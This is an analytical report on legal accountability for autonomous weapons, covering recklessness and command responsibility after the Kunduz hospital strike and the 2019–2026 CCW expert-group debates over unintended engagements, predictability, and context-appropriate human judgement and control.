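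In *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz*, Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, defended the decision that there had been no war crime, arguing that recklessness is not enough for war crimes in targeting and that the strike was not reckless anyway. Whiting thought the ICC would almost certainly not bring charges. Under a recklessness standard, he would expect prosecutors to consider whether the crew were genuinely looking for a military target, how much time they had, and whether the relevant information was scattered among different people.

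The critics have the stronger argument about the official reasoning. Showing that nobody knew the building was a hospital rules out one kind of intent, but investigators also needed to decide whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustified risk. It is less clear that a court would have convicted, because the crew sincerely believed they had found the right building and a prosecutor would have had to prove how seriously they took their own doubts.

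### Commanders and their subordinates

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior can be criminally liable when subordinates commit crimes. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute covers a commander who "should have known", so a commander can be liable for a kind of negligence that would not be enough to convict someone of the crime itself.

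Command responsibility requires a crime by somebody else, and an autonomous weapon cannot have the state of mind that makes an act a crime. A superior also cannot teach it the law or punish it. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers nevertheless compare a commander's relationship with a weapon to that with a subordinate. If the weapon were treated as a subordinate, a commander who never asked about its error rate could be liable on the ground that he or she should have known. Bo and colleagues note that the comparison conflicts with the guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019, under which people cannot transfer accountability to machines and should not treat weapons as if they were human.

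The doctrine of command responsibility still covers the people who operate the weapons. If a sergeant deliberately loads a target profile that matches civilian buses, and her captain finds out and does nothing, the captain may be guilty. If the sergeant chose the profile by honest mistake, she has committed no war crime, so the captain cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns that policy writers blur this law when they call a person who uses an AI system its "commander". Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their legal duties, which assumes that those subordinates can understand them. He argues that courts should instead apply individual criminal responsibility, under which operators, programmers and decision-makers answer for their own acts.

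The warning is sound as criminal law. If prosecutors charged an officer as the "commander" of a munition, the defence could argue that no subordinate had committed a crime. The warning applies less well to Directive 3000.09, whose "commanders" are officers in charge of people. Armies have also long used the term "tank commander" without implying that the tank is a subordinate.

Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), uses the doctrine in another way. Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders do not pull every trigger, he points out, but they plan the operation, set limits on force and train their troops. He would therefore require a weapon's design to let commanders do three things:

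- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

In Miller's example, a weapon that hunts tanks is slightly more likely than a person to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. A commander might use it only on stretches of road far from towns and keep her attack helicopters for the towns, where human pilots are better at telling enemy forces from civilians. To use the weapon nearer the towns, she might need to enter protected sites into its software or have a person supervise it. If the enemy might jam the link to that person, she should be able to set in advance whether the weapon continues or stops attacking if the link is lost.

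Miller defines "meaningful human control" in terms officers would recognise, with more control required as the danger to civilians rises. His model is less reliable as a basis for prosecution. Citing article 86(2) of the Protocol, he writes that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to prevent the weapon's wrongful use of force. But that provision concerns breaches by subordinates, so it does not cover a strike that went wrong only because of the weapon. As Kgomosotho argues, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal.

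### When the state is responsible

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the general rules of state responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the articles as reflecting customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually easy for a military strike. Under article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including the acts of an operator who defies orders.

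These general rules do not require proof that anyone was at fault, but the specific rule the state is accused of breaking may depend on what people knew or could have found out. The table shows how four rules apply when a munition hits a family's car, either because of a defect that competent testers could not have found or because of an error rate that the commander disregarded.

| Rule | What matters | Undiscoverable fault | Disregarded error rate |
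|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking civilians | Whether someone made them the object of attack; lawyers dispute whether this covers only deliberate attacks | Probably no breach | Disputed |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Whether the attackers directed the weapon, and could direct it, at a military objective | Probably no breach | Breach if the errors made the attack indiscriminate |
| Proportionality | The harm the attackers expected or should have expected | No breach if the expected harm was acceptable | Breach if the expected harm was excessive |
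| Precautions | Whether the attackers took feasible care | No breach if they did | Breach if they skipped a feasible safeguard |

According to Bo and colleagues, the United States told the GGE in 2021 that unintended civilian harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had written in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the harm they cause, "including due to malfunction". The two statements are compatible if only some malfunctions are breaches, but Switzerland emphasises the state's liability and the United States emphasises the possibility of a blameless accident. The US position is sound for the undiscoverable fault in the table, but it does not protect a state whose forces knew of the error rate and neglected a feasible safeguard.

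Kgomosotho is much stricter, arguing that most or all "unintended engagements" would be indiscriminate attacks, which states must not carry out at all, so a policy of reducing them to "acceptable levels" lowers the legal standard. This goes too far, because the Patriot crew that shot down an allied Tornado did not break the rules protecting civilians, and a reasonable mistake about a warehouse may be lawful. His objection is stronger where an army knows that its weapon will regularly select civilian vehicles as targets and treats how often this happens as an engineering matter.

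A state can also break the law long before an attack. A party to the Protocol that buys a munition from a private company and fields it without a legal review breaches its own duty, even if the company's engineers are not its agents. The engineers' mistakes are attributable to the state if they worked under its instructions, direction or control.

A state responsible for a violation must stop it and make full reparation, and may have to offer guarantees that it will not happen again. The right to claim these remedies generally belongs to other states. Afghanistan could in theory have made a claim over Kunduz, but the gunship had been supporting Afghan forces. MSF complained that the victims could not sue the US military in either Afghanistan or the United States, and could not claim compensation.

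### Is there an accountability gap?

Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that such a weapon could do serious wrong without any person being guilty. The United States replies that machines are not moral agents, so the people who use them remain answerable. Kgomosotho dislikes much of the Pentagon's vocabulary but agrees on this.

The reply correctly identifies who has the duties, but it does not show that a prosecutor could convict any of them. At Kunduz, people made every decision and investigators identified 16 of them, but none stood trial. Part of the gap in accountability therefore comes from the uncertainty about recklessness, not from machines. States could narrow that part by adopting Ohlin's proposed crime, without agreeing on any rule about autonomy.

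Autonomy may still widen the gap. An engineer chooses the images that train a weapon to recognise tanks, an official approves the tests, a planner sets the search area and an officer launches the munition, perhaps years later. Each may make a small error that is not a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it, which would rule out nearly every engineer.

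Evidence of recklessness may also be harder to find. At Kunduz the crew's spoken doubts are the best evidence that they knew of a risk, but a munition has no crew to express doubts. The munition may record how closely the car matched the target profile, and the Senate bill on human responsibility would require such records. A log might show that the munition attacked on a weak match, but it would not prove that a person knew this at the time.

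Miller answers the related charge that commanders escape liability whenever a well-tested weapon does something nobody could foresee. He compares such a case to a satellite-guided bomb that hits a house because of an unexpected fault. The strike is a tragedy but probably not a violation. The commander must then have the fault investigated and try to prevent it from happening again, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs regardless. Miller therefore considers an error truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

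This works for a fault that repeats, but less well for software that fails differently in each new setting. A munition that mistook a bus for a tank may next mistake a greenhouse for a radar station. If 200 munitions with the same flaw fly on the same night, the first failure may be very large. Units also have to report errors to one another, or several commanders could each encounter the same failure for the first time.

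Miller accepts that investigators often cannot work out why an AI system acted as it did. Unless engineers can make such systems understandable, he expects that commanders will either severely restrict the weapons or conclude that using them would be unlawful.

If no one could have discovered the fault, convicting anyone would be unjust. The victims would still need help, and a state could promise to compensate civilians its autonomous weapons harm, whether or not anyone broke the law. The families at Kunduz received condolence payments but had no right to demand them.

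## How states argued over intent and unintended engagement

In 2018 the United States proposed to the GGE on LAWS that weapons should carry out what commanders intend and that governments should work to reduce unintended engagements. Other governments accepted the second idea within a year, and it was still in their draft in September 2026. The first idea made little progress. The GGE's rolling text, as of December 2025, does not mention a commander's intent. Its main rule on a weapon's effects depends instead on whether people can anticipate and limit them.

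### What the group agreed in 2019

The phrase "unintended engagements" appears in paragraph 23(a) of the group's 2019 report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting seven years later, records Russia's delegate reading the paragraph aloud. In the paragraph's first sentence, the risk of civilian casualties and precautions against incidental harm "must be considered" throughout the design, development, testing and deployment of these weapons. The second sentence lists other risks that "should be considered, as appropriate": unintended engagements, loss of control of the system, proliferation, and acquisition by terrorist groups.

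The phrase is therefore in the weaker half of the paragraph, where it follows "should" rather than "must". It also covers less than it does in the Pentagon's directive, which counts unacceptable harm to civilians as an unintended engagement. The first sentence of the 2019 paragraph already deals with civilians, so the phrase mostly adds other kinds of mistakes, such as friendly fire.

A government could comply with little effort. If its engineers find that a radar-hunting munition sometimes mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, they must consider the danger to passengers and airport staff, but the paragraph does not specify how far they must reduce that danger or when they must abandon the weapon.

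The group also finalized its eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed them later that year. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines, and forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. States should review new weapons as their legal obligations require and guard against theft, hacking and terrorist use. None of the eleven mentions commander's intent or unintended engagements. The closest is that states should assess and reduce risks at each stage from a weapon's design to its deployment.

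So the United States came away from 2019 with an agreed phrase but no agreed definition of it.

### The joint proposal of 2022

Three years later Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper, listed as "Principles and Good Practices" in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The joint paper gave "unintended engagement" a much larger role. *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022) describes how delegations discussed the paper at informal online meetings on 27 and 29 June.

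The US delegation traced the term "unintended engagement" to the 2019 conclusions, although a Pentagon directive had used it since 2012. It explained that the joint paper organized its risk-reduction measures around the concept and sorted them into four categories. The delegation preferred the term to a phrase about civilian harm because it also covers harm to medical personnel and the possible escalation of a conflict. International humanitarian law protects army medics, but they are not civilians, so a rule limited to civilian casualties would not cover them.

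In Varella and Pytlak's account, nobody objected to the term on the grounds that it came from one state's policy. Austria called the term important but disputed the claim that autonomous weapons would be more precise. It expected them to produce more generalised targeting decisions, with a single approach for every situation. It also wanted the group to discuss weapons that learn after launch and stop following the program their makers intended.

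The ICRC traced all the risks to the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A munition may therefore hit the airport's radar without malfunctioning. The US definition also covers that strike, but a government that looks for the cause of such strikes in faulty parts and poorly trained crews may not ask whether anyone should have launched the munition there.

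Article 36 argued that limits on area and duration should be legal rules and not just ways of mitigating risk, even if states had to leave the exact limits open or decide them case by case. The US delegation replied two days later that reducing accidents was a practical problem and that the best way to understand it was to examine good practice with automated systems.

Both sides had a point. Engineers and instructors do need practical guidance, and a treaty could not contain a training manual. But the consequences of ignoring a limit depend on whether it is good practice or a binding rule. A commander who ignores a two-hour limit on a search has made a poor decision if the limit is good practice, but has acted unlawfully if it is a rule, and other states can then complain of a breach.

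Pakistan thought that the term "risk mitigation" did not adequately cover the security side of the problem, because countries perceive risks differently. The United Kingdom warned that too much regulation could stop artificial intelligence from helping forces apply the law, a risk that had received little attention. Stop Killer Robots objected that each state could interpret voluntary practices in its own way and that nobody could enforce them. As a compromise, the Philippines suggested that states negotiate a treaty and put the voluntary measures in an annex. The United States itself accepted that good practices were not the whole solution, but thought they would help governments work out what new standards to develop.

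The joint paper was one of several competing proposals that year, including a draft treaty protocol from eleven states. The GGE endorsed none of them in the report it adopted on 29 July 2022. The report's conclusions list the options under discussion, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. They do not use the phrase "unintended engagement", but they state that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

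### From good practices to draft articles

In 2023 the same six states tabled a new text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as draft articles on autonomous weapon systems, with the subtitle "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". The states had offered principles and practices the year before, but they now offered prohibitions in a form that negotiators could put into a treaty or a political declaration.

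The move partly met Article 36's demand for rules, but the words "on the basis of" IHL limit its effect. If a prohibition only follows from existing law, a state that violates it has already broken the law, and an article stating it is useful because it makes the violation easier to recognise. The rival Draft Protocol VI had 14 sponsors by then, most of them Latin American, and Pakistan proposed its own legal instrument.

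Support for the draft articles grew to 11 sponsors in the 2025 version, which kept the same title, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The new sponsors were Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all NATO members in central and eastern Europe. By then, however, delegations were doing most of their drafting on the Chair's rolling text.

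### Two standards in the rolling text

By December 2025 the rolling text included both approaches to weapons that do something their users did not want. Unintended engagements were covered in the part on accountability, and the ability to anticipate effects in the part on prohibitions and human control.

| Text | Operative words | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusions | Unintended engagements among the risks that "should be considered, as appropriate" | Thinking about the risk |
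| Rolling text, accountability | "to mitigate the risk of unintended engagements, States should provide" | Supplying understandable interfaces, guidance and training |
| Rolling text, measures of control | Effects that users can "adequately" anticipate and control | Limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Rolling text, prohibitions | Effects in attack that "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Not using the weapon in those circumstances |

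The three things states should provide to prevent unintended engagements are close to what the Pentagon's directive already requires of the US military services, so the United States would have had to change little to follow this sentence.

The measure in the draft that comes closest to addressing intent is that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. This protects the settings a commander chose, but not the purpose behind them. The munition that destroyed the empty bridge would have met this requirement because its instructions never changed.

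The rolling text also moved unintended engagements from a list of technical and security risks to consider while building a weapon, where they had appeared in 2019, to the subject of accountability, where they concerned the people who would have to answer for using one.

### Accidents and automation bias

On 2 September 2026 the United States proposed adding automation bias to the sentence on unintended engagements, so that states would provide interfaces, guidance and training to mitigate both. Its delegate argued that automation bias is a problem of personnel and so belongs with the measures meant for them. The United Kingdom supported the change, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting.

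Automation bias can lead to unintended engagements, because a crew that trusts its computer too readily is more likely to fire on the wrong aircraft. But under a separate paragraph of the draft, states should also take measures against automation bias in general. If the US wording had replaced that paragraph, the remedies would have been limited to interfaces, guidance and training. These would not necessarily help an operator who has to approve 200 targets in a shift, because he needs fewer targets.

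Russia proposed weakening the sentence further, to say that states "may" provide these things "on a voluntary basis", because national practice differs. Chile took the opposite position and called the three measures a minimum. Its delegate added that they reduce the risk of unintended attacks but do not change the legal rules on who is responsible for one. Without that clarification, a government might argue that nobody was responsible for an unintended attack because the crew had completed the approved course.

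Italy linked unintended engagements to another disputed paragraph, on whether a weapon's behaviour must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It considered traceability and explainability safeguards against such engagements, because people who understand how a system reached a result can look for biases and correct them. Armenia supported the same four terms to help reduce "the risks of malfunction and unintended outcomes". That wording comes close to treating harm as a fault in the machine, the weakness in the approach that the ICRC had exposed in 2022.

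### Russia's amendment

Russia, not the United States, was the most determined defender of the 2019 language. On 2 September, and again the next day, it asked the group to add the whole of paragraph 23(a) to the draft report's paragraph 32, which bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Russia had made the same proposal at earlier sessions. It argued that the group had already agreed the wording by consensus, and that the wording addressed risks at every stage of a weapon's life.

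The 2019 consensus on the language was a fair argument for keeping it somewhere in the report, but paragraph 32 was an odd place for it. The ban determines whether a commander may launch a particular attack. Adding a list of things that designers and testers should consider "as appropriate" would have mixed a prohibition with advice, and a state accused of breaking the ban could have defended itself by citing the studies it had carried out.

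The US delegation did not adopt the idea. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, its delegate answers only in general terms, saying that earlier reports had addressed much of this and that it would help to know what was insufficient about the earlier language.

For the same 2019 paragraph, India instead proposed that states commit not to transfer autonomous weapons to terrorists or non-state armed groups, citing the risk of terrorist acquisition. Its delegate argued that such groups have no intention of limiting civilian casualties and mean to attack civilians. He also said that they do not have to comply with IHL, which is wrong for armed groups that are parties to a conflict, but his point about their aims is sound. Delegations in this debate rarely considered users with unlawful intentions, whom better training and clearer screens would only make more effective.

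India's remedy was to prevent the user from obtaining the weapon. That cannot work against a state's own commander who intends to attack civilians. The draft addressed that case with a separate prohibition on directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects.

### Must people be able to anticipate the effects?

Critics and supporters of paragraph 32 read it very differently. Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated" and leave only "limited". Its delegate pointed out that article 51 of Additional Protocol I refers to effects that cannot be limited, but not to anticipating them. The law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm using the information available to them. In Israel's view, unexpected events, which are common in battle, do not make a weapon unlawful.

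The United States called the paragraph unclear. It was willing to work with the concepts of limiting and anticipating, but would not support a new prohibition on matters that existing prohibitions already covered. If the existing prohibitions did cover everything in the paragraph, repeating them would not have restricted US forces any further. The US objection makes more sense as a concern about how a new prohibition would be interpreted, since lawyers tend to assume that a separate prohibition adds something.

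Austria found these objections hard to understand. Its delegate said the paragraph had long been in the draft without any delegation questioning it, and that it fully reflected existing law. In an August working paper, the ICRC had urged states to keep the paragraph because it put into practice the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. An academic delegate speaking for Utrecht University and a partner institute argued that the duties to take precautions and to weigh incidental harm already presuppose that people can foresee an attack's effects.

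Singapore had answered Israel's main concern earlier in the week, while discussing a related paragraph on human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated" for the same group of paragraphs. Adding "reasonably" to paragraph 32 would also have met much of Israel's concern there, and would have matched the legal standard for judging commanders.

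Israel was right that article 51 does not contain the word. But the requirement has a good basis in article 57, which bars attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. Nobody can apply that test to a weapon whose effects are unknown. The draft also qualified both verbs with "as required by IHL", which made the paragraph hard to read as a demand for certainty.

The requirement that effects be anticipated would matter most for a weapon with small but unpredictable effects. A munition might, for example, carry a warhead that can destroy one vehicle and damage nothing around it. Its users confine it to an industrial estate for ten minutes, but its software chooses among vehicles in ways its testers cannot explain. Its effects are in one sense limited, but nobody can anticipate whether it will hit an army truck or a civilian van. With Israel's deletion, a government could argue that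 paragraph 32 allowed the launch. The Chair's wording prohibited it, because the effects had to be both anticipated and limited. Under either version, the duty to verify targets would still be an obstacle to the launch.

### Reliable or predictable

Delegations had much the same argument about testing. Pakistan's delegate said that a weapon is predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. The American idea of carrying out a commander's intent is closer to reliability. A munition may be very reliable because it always attacks whatever matches its target profile, even though the crew has no idea what will match in an unfamiliar valley.

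The United States proposed that testing should assess reliability, and left out the other three terms, "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". China wanted to delete the same three, arguing that international rules should not interfere too far in countries' domestic affairs. Russia complained that nobody had defined the terms. Israel would have kept "sufficiently predictable and reliable" but dropped "explainable" and "traceable", and India was also willing to work on predictability and reliability.

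Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, so it wanted the word "adequately" back in the text. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier of this kind. The request was reasonable, because a commander does not need to predict every movement of a munition, only whether the strikes it might carry out would be lawful.

On 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft that kept reliability, predictability and traceability but removed explainability. Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal. Predictability, which mattered more to the dispute over intent, was still in the text at that point.

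### The last two days

The Chair also went through the main changes in his revised draft that morning. In the United Nations transcript, he mentions no change to the sentence on unintended engagements. Paragraph 32 was still in the draft that afternoon, when Russia repeated its amendment and the United States its objections. The Chair then set the paragraph aside, observing that one delegation was proposing an almost entirely new text and another wanted drastic changes.

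More editing followed before the group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. The provision on legal reviews was paragraph 38 on 3 September, but it was paragraph 37 in the UN transcript of a statement Türkiye made a few hours before adoption, so an earlier paragraph had been removed or merged with another. It may have been the ban in paragraph 32, since both the United States and Israel had opposed its wording. The numbering does not prove this, because delegations were also rewriting the nearby paragraphs on human judgement and control.

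Removing the ban would not have made any unlawful attack lawful. The elements are not binding, and Türkiye put on record that they neither create new obligations nor expand existing ones. The Protocol and customary law would still forbid indiscriminate attacks. But future negotiators would have lost an agreed statement that a force may not use a weapon when it cannot tell what the weapon will do. They would have had to argue for that statement again, against governments that could point to its removal.

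### What the choice of words changes

The two standards overlap, but each covers cases that the other misses.

| Case | Sentence on unintended engagements | Ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot battery shoots down an allied aircraft | Covers it | Usually does not apply, because the rules on attacks do not protect allied aircrew on a combat mission |
| A crew sends a radar-hunting munition over a city without knowing which civilian transmitters match its profile | Covers the risk, which interfaces, guidance and training should reduce | Forbids the launch |
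| A fault that competent testers could not have found sends a munition into a house | Covers it | Probably does not forbid the launch, if the effects that users could foresee were lawful |
| A commander deliberately destroys a water plant that serves only civilians | Does not cover it | Does not forbid it if the effects are foreseeable and limited, though the ban on attacking civilian objects does |

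A force that cares about its own pilots and its allies has good reason to track unintended engagements, and the ban would be a poor substitute for that. In the second case, the ban would protect civilians better because it applies to the decision to launch, before any accident happens. It also puts the burden on the user, since a crew that does not know which transmitters are in the city has to find out or keep the munition away.

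The sentence on unintended engagements imposes no duty on that crew at the time of launch. Their government could have complied with it fully by giving them a clear display, a good manual and months of training. If they then launched the munition over a city they knew nothing about, only the ban would make the launch itself a violation.

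## How states argued over judgement and control

One of the longest arguments in the GGE on LAWS was over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two rival standards. The United States preferred "judgement", while Austria, the ICRC and most campaigners wanted "control". The group's rolling text of December 2025 describes such judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. In September 2026 the group adopted a version of the phrase by consensus, after delegations had cut much of the text around it.

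### What each word was for

Campaigners had asked for "meaningful human control", but the December draft does not contain the word "meaningful". On 1 September 2026, during the group's last session, two organisations held a side event whose title, in the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The replacement term, "context-appropriate", was in use by 2025, when the Chair submitted a background paper on it. The paper's title, as listed by Reaching Critical Will, pairs judgement and control with the weapons' "critical functions", which in this debate means identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

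The pairing matters because people can control a weapon in ways that do not protect civilians. An officer might closely supervise a munition's route and fuel but have no influence over what it attacks. The December draft therefore calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of the three critical functions.

The term "context-appropriate" allows human involvement to vary, so a ship's automatic gun on the open sea could need less than a munition circling over a town. This partly answers the US objection that no single level of involvement suits every weapon. The term is close to "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive and has the same weakness, since each government would decide for itself what the context requires.

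The draft joined "judgement" and "control" with "and", so it covered both operators who approve targets by reflex and crews who judge carefully but cannot recall their munitions.

The phrase also gives judgement and control a purpose, which is "to ensure" compliance with the law. This resembles the US view that control is a means and not an end. A government could argue from this that if an attack was lawful, the people behind it must have had enough control. The draft's list of measures that states "should" take was a partial safeguard against that argument. The measures included limits on how people use the weapon, and a way to deactivate it in time or make it destroy or disable itself.

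### Good faith and care

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

The US wording is closer to the Protocol's rules on attacks, which require "constant care" to spare civilians but do not mention human control. An operator who approves targets by reflex might be acting in good faith, but he would not be taking care, so the US wording would not necessarily excuse him.

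However, good faith and care describe how a person behaves, not what a weapon must allow that person to do. A crew could study a valley in good faith and with care, launch a munition that hunts radars for two hours, and meet the US standard. If a field hospital then set up beside one of the radars, the crew could do nothing about it. A standard of control would at least require somebody to ask before launch whether the crew needed a radio link or a shorter flight.

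The two phrases differ less in practice if "control" includes limits set in advance, as it did in the December draft. A crew that had chosen a short flight over an empty valley could then say it had exercised control as well as care. The US delegation may have worried less about this draft than about how courts or later negotiators would interpret "control". On a narrow reading, it means being able to intervene during the attack, and requiring that would rule out some weapons the United States already uses.

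According to the Lieber Institute, the United States has also repeatedly argued that fixed standards would hold back forces whose adversaries face no such limits. This is a serious objection to a rule that only careful states would accept. It is less convincing within the CCW, where a new rule needs the agreement of Russia and China, although agreeing to a text does not oblige a state to join a protocol or to obey it.

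States disagreed over the choice of words because they disagreed about the purpose of the whole text. Some delegations objected to "control" because it does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the group's safeguards could meet twenty-first-century challenges, not whether the words had appeared in IHL before. The ICRC said the text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures where these weapons create new problems.

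The group's mandate supports Pakistan and the ICRC on this point. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) records that the group was to formulate elements "of an instrument", a phrase that does not limit an instrument to restating existing law. But the US objection still has force against any sentence that presents a new measure as already binding. The December draft mostly avoided this by saying that states "should" take the measures.

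The United States had already avoided the term "human control" in 2018, before the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which Varella connects to the US refusal. The Pentagon also reached a contract with another AI company, OpenAI. Under the wording Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". US policy has no such general requirement, so the promise may have little effect. Still, the department was willing to use the term in a contract while US diplomats were keeping it out of an international text.

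### Where the main governments stood

In September 2025, the US delegation argued that the group needed both quality and consensus and could achieve both, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States did not reject an agreed text as such, but it objected to a common threshold of control and preferred that states put existing law into practice.

Russia was more willing to accept the word "control". According to the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

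Russia accepted the word but wanted to leave its content to each government, while the United States resisted the word. Under either approach, one army could treat the decision to launch a munition as sufficient human involvement and another could insist on a radio link, without either breaking an agreed rule. At the same meeting, Austria warned against such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and wanted a protocol to settle the question.

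Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. In the United Nations transcript for 4 September, its delegate says that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. She also says that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a human has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

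The December draft did not require constant direct control. A munition with no radio link that destroyed itself after two hours could have satisfied the measure on deactivation. Türkiye was therefore ruling out a reading that the draft did not support, though a later court or treaty conference might have adopted it. Türkiye's claim that control adds no new standard is harder to assess. If "control" means only what distinction, proportionality and precautions already require, Türkiye is right, but the word then serves mainly to remind commanders of those duties.

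China was more open to new rules than Russia. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies if states did so within the CCW and by consensus. But China had also tried to remove three of the four technical qualities set out in the draft for these weapons, including predictability, which human judgement depends on.

The United Kingdom stressed the consensus itself. It called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject and wanted the next mandate to have broad support. On 3 September its delegate told the group that lawyers and engineers elsewhere would still have to work out what the agreed principles meant, which was realistic given that many governments had accepted the same words for different reasons.

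The ICRC considered a requirement of judgement and control essential but not sufficient. In its August working paper, it urged states to keep the detailed measures under that requirement and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One reason, which had not featured much in the argument over control, was that police forces may acquire such weapons if armies develop them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An officer who has carefully limited where and when a weapon operates may still be unable to assess whether force against each person it targets would meet that standard.

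### The human role from draft to draft

The Chair presented the December draft to observers, including campaign groups, in an online meeting on 28 January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes the meeting as showing cautious optimism. New versions followed in March and June. The Chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July and revised it on 3 September. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so "paragraph 36" can refer to different provisions.

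| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Drafts of July and 3 September 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Box III, paragraph 6: context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" | Paragraph 36 in July; paragraph 35 on 3 September | Kept, apparently as "control and human judgement" |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Box III, paragraph 7C: no significant change without human intervention | Apparently paragraph 37(d) on 3 September, with the test of a "material" change | Kept; it was paragraph 36(d) a few hours before adoption |
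| Ethics | Box III, paragraph 7A: "due regard for ethical considerations" | In the text until the last day | Removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | None of the four words | All four in July, in paragraph 39(c); all but "explainable" on 3 September | Removed |
| Design and development | Box III, paragraph 8, and Box IV, paragraph 3, extend the rules and human control to these stages | Life-cycle measures in paragraphs 38 and 39 of the July draft | References to design and development removed, though some life-cycle measures remain |

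The final report therefore keeps a general requirement of human involvement. Human Rights Watch thought the report had been badly weakened but counted this requirement among its positive elements. Robert in den Bosch, the Chair, told the preparatory meeting that the report also specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and lists measures for doing so.

Both In den Bosch and Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgement", which suggests that the word order had changed. In the December phrase, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the later one it can be read as applying only to "judgement". A government might then argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a set area supplies the control. Human Rights Watch does not read the report that way, and refers to "human control and judgment". The later word order allows the government's argument, but the argument would be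 weak because another of the report's elements makes people responsible for their decisions about these weapons.

The group added the four technical qualities during 2026 and then removed them, returning on this point to its position of the previous winter. The protests about their removal make this history seem simpler than it was.

The report retains something close to predictability. In den Bosch said the report's life-cycle measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. A crew that understands how its munition will behave in a crowded valley can largely predict the result. But the July draft also set requirements for the weapon itself. An engineer can test whether a munition responds the same way to the same signal a thousand times, but it is harder to test whether people "can" understand it.

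On 3 September the Chair removed paragraph 34 of the July draft, a rule on making and acquiring weapons that could not comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

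### The last two nights in September

On Thursday 3 September most delegations seemed ready to finish. South Korea and Canada could accept the Chair's revised draft as it stood. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" but also the minimum, and warned that further deletions might endanger the whole package. Brazil said any wholesale deletion would be untenable.

The United States said it viewed the text much as Switzerland did. It thought the draft handled the balance between prohibitions and regulations well and gave the group a sound basis for going further. In its view, the remaining work was to state the law accurately and to separate legal principles from other commitments, which the US delegate called "really a technical exercise". Russia welcomed the draft as a step towards consensus but wanted more work on new passages that it had not had time to study.

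The Chair then moved discussion of the paragraphs on the human role (34 to 37 in that day's draft) to an informal meeting the same evening, because delegations regarded them as a package and spoke more freely in private. As a result, there is no public transcript of the bargaining over the provisions that mattered most in this dispute.

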